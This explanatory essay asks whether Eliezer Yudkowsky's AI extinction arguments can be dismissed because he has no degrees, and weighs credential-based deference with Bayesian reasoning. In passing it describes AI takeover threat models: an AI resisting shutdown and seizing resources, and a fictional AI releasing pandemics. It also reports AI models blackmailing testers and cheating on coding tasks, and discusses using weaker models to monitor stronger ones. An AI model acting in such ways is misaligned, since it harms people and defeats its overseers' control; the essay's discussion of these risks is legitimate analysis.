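# Dismissing Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI risk arguments for lack of formal degrees

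## What Yudkowsky argues and how critics raise the lack of degrees

The credential argument is the claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about artificial intelligence deserve little or no weight because he has no formal degrees. Yudkowsky openly acknowledges that he has none, and the dispute is over whether that is a reason to discount his warnings.

Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who has argued for about two decades that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. He works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. TIME (2023) counted him among the founders of that field. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of his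 latest book in Asterisk, Clara Collier called him "inarguably the founder".

The AI industry knows Yudkowsky well. Kevin Roose profiled him for The New York Times in September 2025, in a piece that DT Next ran in India as *DoomsdAI*. Roose reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

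### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky published this book in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. It condenses for general readers what the two had been telling AI insiders for years. Its central claim is about superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task, rather than today's chatbots. If any group anywhere builds one with anything like present techniques and understanding, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Émile P. Torres, in a hostile review that the magazine Arc cites, points out that they think a benevolent superintelligence might become feasible one day.

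The reasoning goes roughly like this.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence now. The book's target, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is the attempt by OpenAI and other large companies to make AI "smarter than humans at everything". Human ability is no natural ceiling for such a system. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast, Yudkowsky imagines an AI so far ahead that people would matter to its economy about as much as chimpanzees matter to ours.

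2. Engineers grow these systems more than they design them. They feed a model huge amounts of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come out right. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down in advance, and nobody can yet read the reasons for it off the numbers.

3. Training for success produces something like wants. Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare in December 2025, explains that the authors define wanting by behaviour. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, so they describe it as wanting to win. Any successful chess engine will protect its queen, because protecting the queen helps to win games. A mind that people train to succeed at hard tasks in the world should pick up the same sort of persistence, and companies are already after it, since an agent that pursues goals by itself is worth money.

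4. The makers cannot choose which wants they get. The authors' analogy is human appetite. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate what kept them alive, and the result was a species that craves ice cream and Doritos, which no ancestor ever tasted. Greater intelligence would not repair the mismatch. Yudkowsky's term for this is orthogonality: how clever a system is and how kind it is are separate matters.

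5. Whatever the system ends up wanting, people are in its way. Most goals go better with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, a point that goes by the name of instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky likes a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. His own version is colder: the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

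Why should people lose the contest in the last step? Yudkowsky's answer to Harris was an analogy with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. An expert could not predict the program's next move, since anyone who could would play as well as it did. The same expert could still predict that it would win. So the authors do not think they need to know how a superintelligence would kill people in order to expect that it could. (The book does tell one such story, in which an AI called Sable releases engineered pandemics, but as an illustration.)

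Retellings distort the fourth step most often. In the popular version, somebody tells an AI to run a paperclip factory and it turns the planet into paperclips. Yudkowsky told Harris that people at Google are not dumb enough to give such an order. The original worry was that the AI's makers would fail to give it any goal they had chosen, and that the goal it acquired by accident might be best satisfied by filling the universe with some tiny, worthless molecular shape resembling a paperclip.

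In a March 2016 interview with the science writer John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky gave a simple model of how fast an AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Suppose an AI improves its own design by an amount δ, and the improved system can then find a further improvement of kδ, then k²δ, and so on. If k stays below 1, the gains add up to a finite total, δ/(1 − k), and the process levels off. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is larger than the last and the system becomes far more capable, which the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Which outcome would occur is a fact about how the algorithms behave. Yudkowsky argued for the explosion from indirect evidence, for instance that returns on investment in computer chess did not shrink once programs had passed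 the human level.

Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares puts them above 95 percent, and that both demand an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Yudkowsky had already proposed in a March 2023 article for TIME that governments be ready to bomb a data centre that violated such a ban.

None of the five steps relies on Yudkowsky's standing. A reader can reject the argument by rejecting one of them, and many do. Roose, for example, does not think alignment is hopeless and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. When he raised researchers' progress in studying the inner workings of AI models, Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories.

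### Yudkowsky's schooling

Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade, according to Roose's profile in DT Next, and attended neither high school nor university. When Harris raised this with him in 2018, he agreed and said, "The system didn't fit me that well, and I'm good at self-teaching." He said he had first expected to go into evolutionary psychology or possibly neuroscience, but then discovered probability theory, statistics and decision theory (the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty) and specialised in those.

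Yudkowsky writes on a personal website, "I am not a Ph.D. and should not be addressed as 'Dr. Yudkowsky'." He adds that he has friends in academia but works outside it, and that he writes "extremely slowly in formal mode". He does not inflate his credentials there, so critics have no false claim to expose. He is an autodidact, or self-taught person, and would not object to the term.

Some retellings contain small errors, such as the claim that Yudkowsky dropped out of high school at about fifteen, which overstates his schooling.

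### Where the missing degrees come up

Some writers mention Yudkowsky's lack of degrees as biography, some to add detail to a profile, and some as a reason not to believe him. Only the last use is the credential argument, and it is much rarer in print than the other two.

TIME mentions Yudkowsky's schooling purely as biography. Its 2023 list of influential people in AI describes him as a decision theorist "who did not attend high school or college" and, in the same sentence, as a founder of the field of AI alignment. Roose presents the schooling as an origin story in which Yudkowsky leaves school, reads science fiction avidly, teaches himself computer science and joins the Extropians, an online circle of futurists. Roose reports that some people dismiss Yudkowsky as "an extremist or a crank", but he ties that dismissal to the blunt doomsaying. He mentions Yudkowsky's eighth-grade education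 only later, in a different context, and doesn't link it to the dismissal, though a reader easily could.

With Horgan the schooling starts to do some work. His introduction to the 2016 interview, on Scientific American's blog network, notes that Yudkowsky never attended college and says that his writings "exude the arrogance of the autodidact, edges undulled by formal education". Out of context this sounds like a dismissal. The sentence ends, though, with "but that's part of his charm", and Horgan goes on to call Yudkowsky funny, fresh and provocative. Horgan does think the beliefs preposterous. His stated objection is that the whole idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence outruns ours, is an escapist fantasy that distracts people from climate change and war. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalysing people,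 which never works. Neither of them brought a degree into that exchange. (Horgan did ask separately whether college is overrated. Yudkowsky said it would be very surprising if it were underrated, and cited economists who think a degree has become mostly a way of ranking people against one another.)

RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that often mocks its subjects, is harsher. A March 2021 copy of its article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* states near the top that "he has no formal training in the subjects he writes about", and later lists "no training in his claimed field" alongside a charge that he has almost no accomplishments. This is close to the credential argument, and many readers will take it as that, but the article always combines the missing training with complaints about publications, unfinished projects and unseen computer code, all of which would count against a professor too. It reasons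 directly from his schooling only once, and the conclusion is narrower: somebody with no college degree "may not be in an ideal position to estimate his own intelligence". That is a criticism of conceit, and a reader could fully accept it and still worry about superintelligence.

The same article pokes fun at Yudkowsky's own low opinion of credentials, quoting him as tempted to say that "a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful". Yudkowsky has sometimes brought up degrees himself, which is a difficulty for defenders who want them kept out of the discussion.

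The most hostile of these portraits is *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, an essay for the New Statesman (Watkins, 2025). Watkins retells the early end of Yudkowsky's schooling with heavy sarcasm, as the tale of "an extremely clever boy" who outsmarts his teachers, and declares that the grown man is "not a serious person". His account of the schooling draws on an autobiography that Yudkowsky put online around 2000. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. A critic is free to ignore that request, but Watkins might have mentioned it. Watkins never argues that the lack of a degree makes the book wrong. He says near the end that he can't tell the reader whether AI will one day kill us all, and his complaint is that the book is really about the fear of death.

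The best-known account of people explicitly dismissing Yudkowsky's arguments because he lacks a degree comes from Yudkowsky himself. In his 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, he writes that people who reject his ideas about superintelligence "not uncommonly" explain themselves by asking, "Why should I believe anything Yudkowsky says? He doesn't have a PhD!" He does not name any of these people.

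Yudkowsky also doubts that people who cite his missing PhD are giving their real reason. He thinks they reject the idea instantly because it resembles science fiction or a doomsday cult, then settle on the PhD when someone asks why and they need a respectable reason. He offers two pieces of evidence. First, he also writes about human rationality without a PhD, and the objection does not come up there. Second, when people told Eric Drexler, who had proposed building machines out of individual molecules, to come back with a doctorate, Drexler spent six years on the technical details and earned one under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. As far as Yudkowsky ever heard, none of those people changed their minds. The Drexler story is a single case, told from memory by an interested party. A commenter under the essay replied that someone can sincerely object to the lack of a PhD while treating it as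 one factor among many.

If named critics commonly dismissed Yudkowsky's arguments because he lacks degrees, reviews of the 2025 book should show it, since several reviewers plainly hated the book. They criticized its argument instead. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* demands extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim and finds only "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Among the press verdicts in Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one says the book fails to make "an evidence-based scientific case", and another likens it to a Scientology manual. Collier, in Asterisk, objects to the book's contempt for everyone else who works on AI safety.

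In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Dave Karpf lists what annoyed him and Adam Becker about the book Yudkowsky co-wrote. Becker, whose *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future, said it had the feel of a precocious teenager who never grew out of bad habits, which is about as close as these reviewers come to commenting on schooling. Karpf's main complaint is that the book never properly defines intelligence. A thesis supervisor might have caught that, but anyone can check the complaint by reading the first part of the book, without knowing where its authors studied.

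Other critics question the speaker's motives rather than their lack of degrees. Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who suspect that some of the people warning of AI catastrophe are advertising the power of their own products: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." According to the same article, Becker made a similar point in The Atlantic. This argument would apply at least as strongly to a tenured professor with a start-up as to Yudkowsky.

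The explicit credential argument appears mainly in forum threads, made by people writing under pseudonyms. One commenter said you should regard people with relevant industry experience or academic qualifications as smarter than you on a subject. Another objected that this would make somebody like Yudkowsky automatically wrong. The reply was that it would only make him probably wrong, and that the objector already thinks the same way when choosing a doctor. On a different forum, a critic wrote that Yudkowsky has no education, training or engineering experience in deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, and that some experts think he misunderstands its basics. Whether he understands the basics is a question of competence that a degree would not settle either way.

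The common impression that journalists and scientists dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking a degree seems to come more from anonymous comments, and from his own account of what people say, than from anything named critics have published. Listeners may also infer the argument when a critic only mentions the missing degree. In one thread, a critic who had mentioned it protested that it was simply a fact, and no reason to think the idea of AI risk invalid. Someone else then argued that it was a reason, and defended this as a practical rule of thumb.

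## Does a missing degree weaken an argument?

"He has no degree, so don't believe him" can be a claim about the world or advice to readers. The claim would be that Yudkowsky's conclusion is false because he never went to university. This is an ad hominem fallacy, because it targets the speaker instead of what he said. Whether a superintelligence would kill people depends on how such machines work, not on Yudkowsky's education.

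As advice, the objection that Yudkowsky has no degree means that readers who haven't checked his reasons should give them less weight, because untrained people make more mistakes. This can be good reasoning, and people use it whenever they trust a doctor's guess about a rash over a neighbour's. But it supports a much weaker conclusion than that he is wrong. Someone who gives his argument no weight loses one reason to worry about superintelligence and goes back to whatever they believed before they heard it, without gaining a reason to feel safe.

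### The rule of thumb at its best

The best short defence of the advice comes from the pseudonymous forum commenter who called it a practical rule of thumb. The commenter argued that people are right to judge an idea partly by its origins, since otherwise peer review would be "a silly and pointless exercise". Most scientists want other specialists to examine a claim this drastic before they take it seriously, and the commenter thought specialists had not sufficiently examined the ideas of Yudkowsky or of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. University training also makes people learn things outside their own interests, and the commenter was wary of a theory about advanced AI from two people with "very narrow, informal training in the field". The commenter admitted that nobody should need such a shortcut in theory, but said that people do in practice.

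Peer review and broad training each filter out some bad ideas, so an idea that went through neither is more likely to be bad than one that survived both. But neither is the same as having a degree. Reviewers examine papers, which an autodidact can submit, and a professor who writes a popular book skips peer review just as Yudkowsky did. Bostrom has a doctorate in philosophy, and the commenter's rule excluded him anyway. The commenter was really looking for knowledge of AI and software engineering, and a degree is only a rough sign of that.

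Someone replied that the rule might help a person who didn't know what the writings said. The commenter answered that the writings show how well the two men understand those fields, and that the impression was "not favorable". That is a fair answer, but the commenter was now judging the work, so the rule was no longer needed.

Readers can test how much the degree matters to them by imagining the same book by a professor. Yudkowsky expected that a PhD would change very little for most people. He wrote in 2008 that if he had one, they would call him just some guy with a PhD and tell him to come back with tenure. He guessed that it takes roughly a Nobel Prize before strangers start to believe odd claims on credentials alone.

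If he is right about a particular reader, then the missing degree should not lower that reader's confidence much either. Let H be the claim and D the fact that the author has a degree. Then

P(H) = P(D) × P(H | D) + P(no D) × P(H | no D).

A reader's confidence in an argument before learning about the author's schooling is a weighted average of what it would be after learning that the author has a degree and what it would be after learning that the author has none. If learning of a degree wouldn't change that confidence, learning that there is no degree must not change it either. But if a critic would honestly have believed a professor more, the missing degree is a real reason for that critic to believe the argument less.

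### When the argument replaces its author

Yudkowsky had already given a more general reply in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He grants that authority is evidence. In his example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener, Arthur, gives Barry's claim a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%, and Yudkowsky does not object. Arthur then asks both for a full technical case with references. Their cases are equally good and the references check out, and Yudkowsky says Barry now has "at best a minor advantage".

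His explanation uses an idea from probability theory called screening off, in which knowing one fact makes a second fact uninformative about a third. In his example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and when it runs, the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Given only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. Once someone knows the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

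He draws the same kind of chain for arguments:

Truth → Argument Goodness → Expert Belief

True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to notice good arguments and believe the claims. A person who sees only that an expert believes something can reason backwards, from the belief to some unseen evidence and from the evidence to the truth. A person who has the argument itself can skip the expert:

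P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

By this reasoning, Yudkowsky's schooling matters to people who have only heard that a man named Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone. It should matter much less to people who have worked through the reasons. He tries to apply the principle to himself as well. According to DT Next, he at first resisted Roose's request for a profile because he thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. (He gave in, hoping that the publicity would win people over.)

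Defenders of Yudkowsky who quote the essay's title tend to leave out its concessions. A listener who can't follow the technical parts of an argument hears "just impressive noises" and has to rely mostly on the speaker's authority. A good authority is also more likely to know of any counterevidence, and this advantage remains after the listener has heard the evidence a lesser authority considered. Some steps may rest on intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. Yudkowsky applies this to himself, saying people should believe E. T. Jaynes, a leading writer on Bayesian probability, slightly more than him when both make the same statement about the subject. He adds that a strong argument can overcome this difference, and that because "algebra trumps authority" he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

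Of these concessions, the one about counterevidence should worry Yudkowsky's readers most. If some result in machine learning undermined the claim that training for success produces persistent wants, a self-taught author might not know about it, and a reader who checked every step on the page would not notice the omission. An author with a degree could also miss the result, but is somewhat less likely to.

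Readers of the essay also pointed out that a published argument is often only part of what convinced its author. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes much the same point in defending *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that its authors are so pessimistic because they spent many years looking for solutions and found none. He calls the book introductory and thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. Harms also says that attacking the authors for overconfidence is an ad hominem, since the book's thesis is about what superintelligence would do, not how sure anyone should be. He is right about the thesis, but when Yudkowsky tells a journalist that the odds of doom are 99.5 percent, he is relying partly on experience that nobody else can inspect. A listener who adopts that number is trusting him, and may reasonably ask how reliable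 he is.

### A worked example

In Yudkowsky's equation, "argument" stands for how good the argument actually is. Readers have only their own impression of that, which can be wrong. Some invented numbers show how much this matters.

Suppose half of the arguments of this kind by authors with degrees are sound, compared with a tenth of those by authors without degrees. Suppose also that all readers find 90% of the sound arguments convincing, but skilled readers are convinced by 1% of the unsound ones and lay readers by 60%.

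In a hypothetical set of 1,000 arguments by authors without degrees, 100 are sound. The skilled reader finds 90 of these convincing, along with 9 of the 900 unsound ones, so an argument that convinces the skilled reader has a 90 in 99 chance of being sound, or 91%. The lay reader is also convinced by 90 sound arguments, but by 540 unsound ones as well, so the chance is 90 in 630, or 14%. For authors with degrees, the same calculation gives 99% for the skilled reader and 60% for the lay reader.

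| Chance that the argument is sound | Author has a degree | Author has no degree |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads it | 50% | 10% |
| After it convinces a skilled reader | 99% | 91% |
| After it convinces a lay reader | 60% | 14% |

A skilled reader loses little by ignoring whether the writer has a degree, but a lay reader relies on it to judge whether an argument is probably sound. It is therefore sensible for some people to defer, that is, to adopt a belief because someone they trust holds it, without checking the reasons. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post about how far to trust Yudkowsky, calls deference reasonable for people who do not yet know much about AI or have not spent much time on the arguments.

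If a lay reader can find a skilled reader they trust, asking what that person thought of the argument is better than looking up the author's education. The lay reader can then use the skilled reader's row of the table, where the degree hardly matters.

The results depend heavily on the starting figures. A critic could say that a starting figure of a tenth is far too generous for claims this strange. If only one such argument in a thousand is sound, the chance that this one is sound is about 8% after the skilled reader finds it convincing, and about 0.15% after the lay reader does. On the original figures, though, an argument predicting human extinction still has a 14% chance of being sound if the lay reader finds it convincing. That is high enough to justify looking further, and it gives the argument much more than the "little or no weight" claimed in the credential argument.

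### Why a lay reader might distrust a convincing argument

Some readers are worse off than the lay reader in the example. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had once been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him of Velikovsky's case again. He went back and forth for several more rounds, until he read other cranks. Their cases also seemed unanswerable but contradicted one another, so at least some had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

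Alexander now refuses to change his mind about such subjects however good the argument sounds, and he calls this "the correct Bayesian action". To see why, suppose a reader finds 90% of arguments convincing, whether or not they are sound. Being convinced is then no evidence that an argument is sound, so if it had a 50% or 10% chance of being sound before they read it, it has the same chance afterward.

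This is probably the most respectable reason for a lay reader to hear Yudkowsky out, fail to find a flaw and still not believe him. But it is about the reader's weakness more than the author's. The uneducated person in the essay is the listener, an "average high school dropout" (an "average uneducated person" in a later repost) whom anyone could talk into anything. Someone this easily persuaded should be as careful with a new theory from a professor as with one from an autodidact, unless other professors have accepted it.

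Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The policy works for ancient history because there is settled scholarship to fall back on, but nobody has studied a superintelligence, since none exists yet.

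One commenter under the 2013 post, celandine13, thought Alexander was giving up too early and used AI as the example. This commenter had been confused about whether machines could reach human-level intelligence, so they read papers and textbooks, asked friends who did AI research, and came away with a picture that was incomplete but good enough to live by. They wrote that someone with general scientific training can tell a proof from hand-waving and can see that a claim that needs five separate hypotheses is less likely than one that needs only one. Another commenter objected that they knew people with science PhDs who sound just as sure of themselves and believe global warming is a hoax. So readers can't tell from their own confidence which row of the table they belong in.

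### Criticism that needs no credentials

Critics can engage with the argument without settling whether a missing degree weakens it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science, but they don't mention anyone's schooling. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate software engineering and eventually all valuable work.

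Their main complaint is that the book lacks evidence. Its central claim is about what present training methods produce, so they expected experiments on present AI systems. In the chapter on why AI would acquire the wrong goals, they found a fictional dialogue between two aliens, a series of vignettes about an invented company, and "effectively zero empirical research". They want a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, not proof from a superintelligence, which would be unreasonable to ask for. They think Yudkowsky and Soares explain every new result only after it appears.

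The book's online supplement lists real cases, such as an AI model that blackmailed someone in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. In a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. notes that one version of ChatGPT developed an odd fixation on spirals, which fits their answer less well. S.K. adds that human drives in an AI would be little comfort anyway, given what people have done to one another.

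On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a commenter called nonn objected to the demand for experiments. The commenter argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so much of the case has to be logical, and that it is silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only experiments count, but it is less good against Barnett and colleagues, because they were complaining about exactly this kind of theory, in which the warning signs may never show up in weaker systems.

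The two sides also disagree about evolution. The book uses natural selection to show how a training process can produce unintended appetites. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, while AI training adjusts every number in the model directly. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral and predictably comes to think so too. The same commenter, nonn, objects that engineers change those numbers through a simple scoring formula and a standard update rule, which together are short enough to fit in a genome. In practice, nonn argues, their control is therefore crude. This dispute is about how training works, and a reader could make progress on it with a textbook.

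Much of the rest of the thread was about the authors. One commenter found it hard to read them in good faith, since their company profits from faster AI. Another replied that the same suspicion applies to MIRI, which depends on donors who fear AI. Barnett answered that he had held these views since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged the repost, regretted that so few people had discussed the essay's substance.

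Kraus (2025) is milder in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He finds the book creative and persuasive in places but thinks its thesis is unproven, because Yudkowsky and Soares cannot show how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

On alignment, Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, run clever tests and make changes. He also thinks it is hard to rule out that AI systems will soon be able to help with alignment research while still being safe enough to use. He notes too that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, Sable gets past a series of obstacles, which Kraus treats as a list of things people could strengthen, from security at AI companies to security at biology laboratories. Cheap AI models could also monitor the powerful ones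 for signs of malice.

Kraus's last question is about a premise that much of the book depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test alignment methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Kraus replies that they never explain why there should be such a sharp divide between the two. If ability grows gradually, each generation of systems could help make the next one safe. He thinks 99.5 percent is premature, but he tells sceptics it is far too early to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

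## Publications and past predictions as evidence of reliability

A lay reader who finds Yudkowsky's case convincing, and has no skilled reader to ask, still has more to go on than his schooling. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this predicament, in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use:

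- the arguments each one gives, including how well each answers the other
- agreement from further experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
- signs of self-interest or bias
- their track records, meaning how their earlier claims turned out

A degree is one form of expert appraisal. Goldman explains that established people in a field use it to certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental. Specialists can also show what they think of someone, even someone self-taught, by publishing, citing or hiring him.

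Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them even in a field whose questions they can't answer, because some answers become easy to check with time. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that other people don't. People trained by someone with a proven record have probably picked up some of that knowledge.

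On this account, a degree is indirect evidence of a track record, and it is no more reliable than the record of the field that awards it. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, which has plenty of credentials but, according to Dawes, doubtful expertise. Nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligences do, so no university can certify that someone is good at it. A doctorate in machine learning does certify knowledge of how training works, which bears on several steps of Yudkowsky's argument.

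### What specialists make of Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited, and he and Bostrom wrote the ethics chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss one of the 2008 chapters in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. They report his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but expect that their designs may be flawed and that the system will change as it learns.

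Editors and textbook authors who include an idea think it is worth a student's time, but they don't vouch for its truth. For example, Yudkowsky presented a theory of intelligence in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he wrote in 2002 for an academic volume about AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel infers from a 2005 article that Yudkowsky expected a successor to this theory to let a very small team build such an AI. Yudkowsky later said he no longer considered the theory useful for building one.

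Yudkowsky influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but fans exaggerate how much. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called the book "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". Another commenter had found an exchange from December 1998 on the Extropians' mailing list. In it, the self-taught Yudkowsky argues for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom, a trained philosopher, answers that an AI could be highly intelligent and have no motive to act morally. Bostrom's answer is an early version of orthogonality, now one of the main premises of Yudkowsky's case. A third commenter pointed out that some of the book's terms for a rapid takeover by AI come from Yudkowsky's blog posts.

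Sam Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI is also evidence of influence. It hardly shows that Altman agrees with him, since Altman went on to build what Yudkowsky says nobody should build.

How much should a novice make of it when several people do agree with Yudkowsky? Goldman has a formula for this. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two people's believing it. The strength of their joint belief as evidence is

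P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The last fraction measures how much evidence the second person adds. A blind follower agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the fraction is 1, and any number of such followers adds no evidence. If Y would agree with X 80% of the time when X is right and 20% of the time when X is wrong, the fraction is 4, so Y's agreement does add evidence.

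One commenter under Garfinkel's post offered Nate Soares as a second very able person who came to the field later and reached about the same odds of doom. Someone replied that nobody was likely to become director of MIRI, as Soares did, without agreeing, which makes his agreement weaker evidence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a better case. The Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas, found none, and became a donor. Someone who looks for objections has some chance of noticing a bad argument, although a few days is a short search. In another conversation with GiveWell, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of human-level AI, as telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit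 that he's right". This is a specialist's direct appraisal, though it was reported by a donor.

### Karnofsky's request for accomplishments

These endorsements did not satisfy Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute. In the part that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he said he saw "no qualifications or achievements" that made its staff look suited to their task. He wanted successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations rather than degrees. Failing those, he wanted impressive people to say on the record that they agreed with the institute's specific claims. Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but their speeches made him suspect that both disagreed with it about the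 danger.

Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and enjoyed them. He did not think they proved that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than good essays about basketball would prove that their author could play. He also complained that when people rejected the institute's arguments, it tended to blame their poor reasoning, which gave it no reason to improve the arguments.

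Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser still defended the institute as a good cause for donors in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. In the discussion of the critique, he added that he had solved almost every management problem by reading what experts recommend, asking people who had solved the same problem, and doing what they said.

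That admission worried one reader, who asked: if the institute had neglected the basic books on running a nonprofit, how likely was it that its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers also came from neglecting the basics? This is a better objection to an autodidact than the missing degree, because a critic can check it by looking for standard results that Yudkowsky gets wrong or leaves out.

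Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk and, according to Gwern, oversaw donations of millions of dollars to MIRI and similar groups. He had assumed that experts had good answers to the worry, but found that they had barely thought about it. Bostrom's book also mattered a great deal to him, though he felt that its message was very similar to MIRI's, only stated more clearly and carefully. Clearer writing may explain why Bostrom succeeded where Yudkowsky had not, but Bostrom's Oxford professorship probably helped too.

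### Yudkowsky against philosophers and physicists

Yudkowsky also writes confidently about subjects with many specialists, so his work there is a fair test of how well an autodidact does without supervision. In August 2023, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called him egregiously wrong about three topics in philosophy: zombies, decision theory and animal consciousness.

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no consciousness. Some philosophers argue that if such a being is possible, consciousness must be something non-physical. Yudkowsky wrote that the standard name for this position is epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. The critic replied that the standard name is non-physicalism, and that a non-physicalist can think that consciousness moves our bodies. Yudkowsky answered by quoting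 the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* on what a zombie is. The critic then quoted the same article, which says that believers in zombies "do not seem compelled to be epiphenomenalists". Yudkowsky said his real point was that these philosophers are confused about what the thought experiment shows. That may be so, but it doesn't correct his description of what they believe.

A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken about zombies and far too confident on all three topics, but corrected the critic on several points. The commenter said the zombie error is subtle and students make much worse ones. The critic, who was still an undergraduate, admitted he had exaggerated in saying that no student would make it. Very few philosophers believe that animals lack consciousness, but some serious ones have, including Peter Carruthers, who has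 since changed his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares had also submitted a paper on their decision theory to a philosophy journal, and one reviewer, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, thought it might be publishable after revision. The commenter called this "a genuinely exceptional achievement" for people with no formal training in philosophy. The other reviewer rejected the paper, but Soares and a philosophy professor later published a defence of the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the best in the field.

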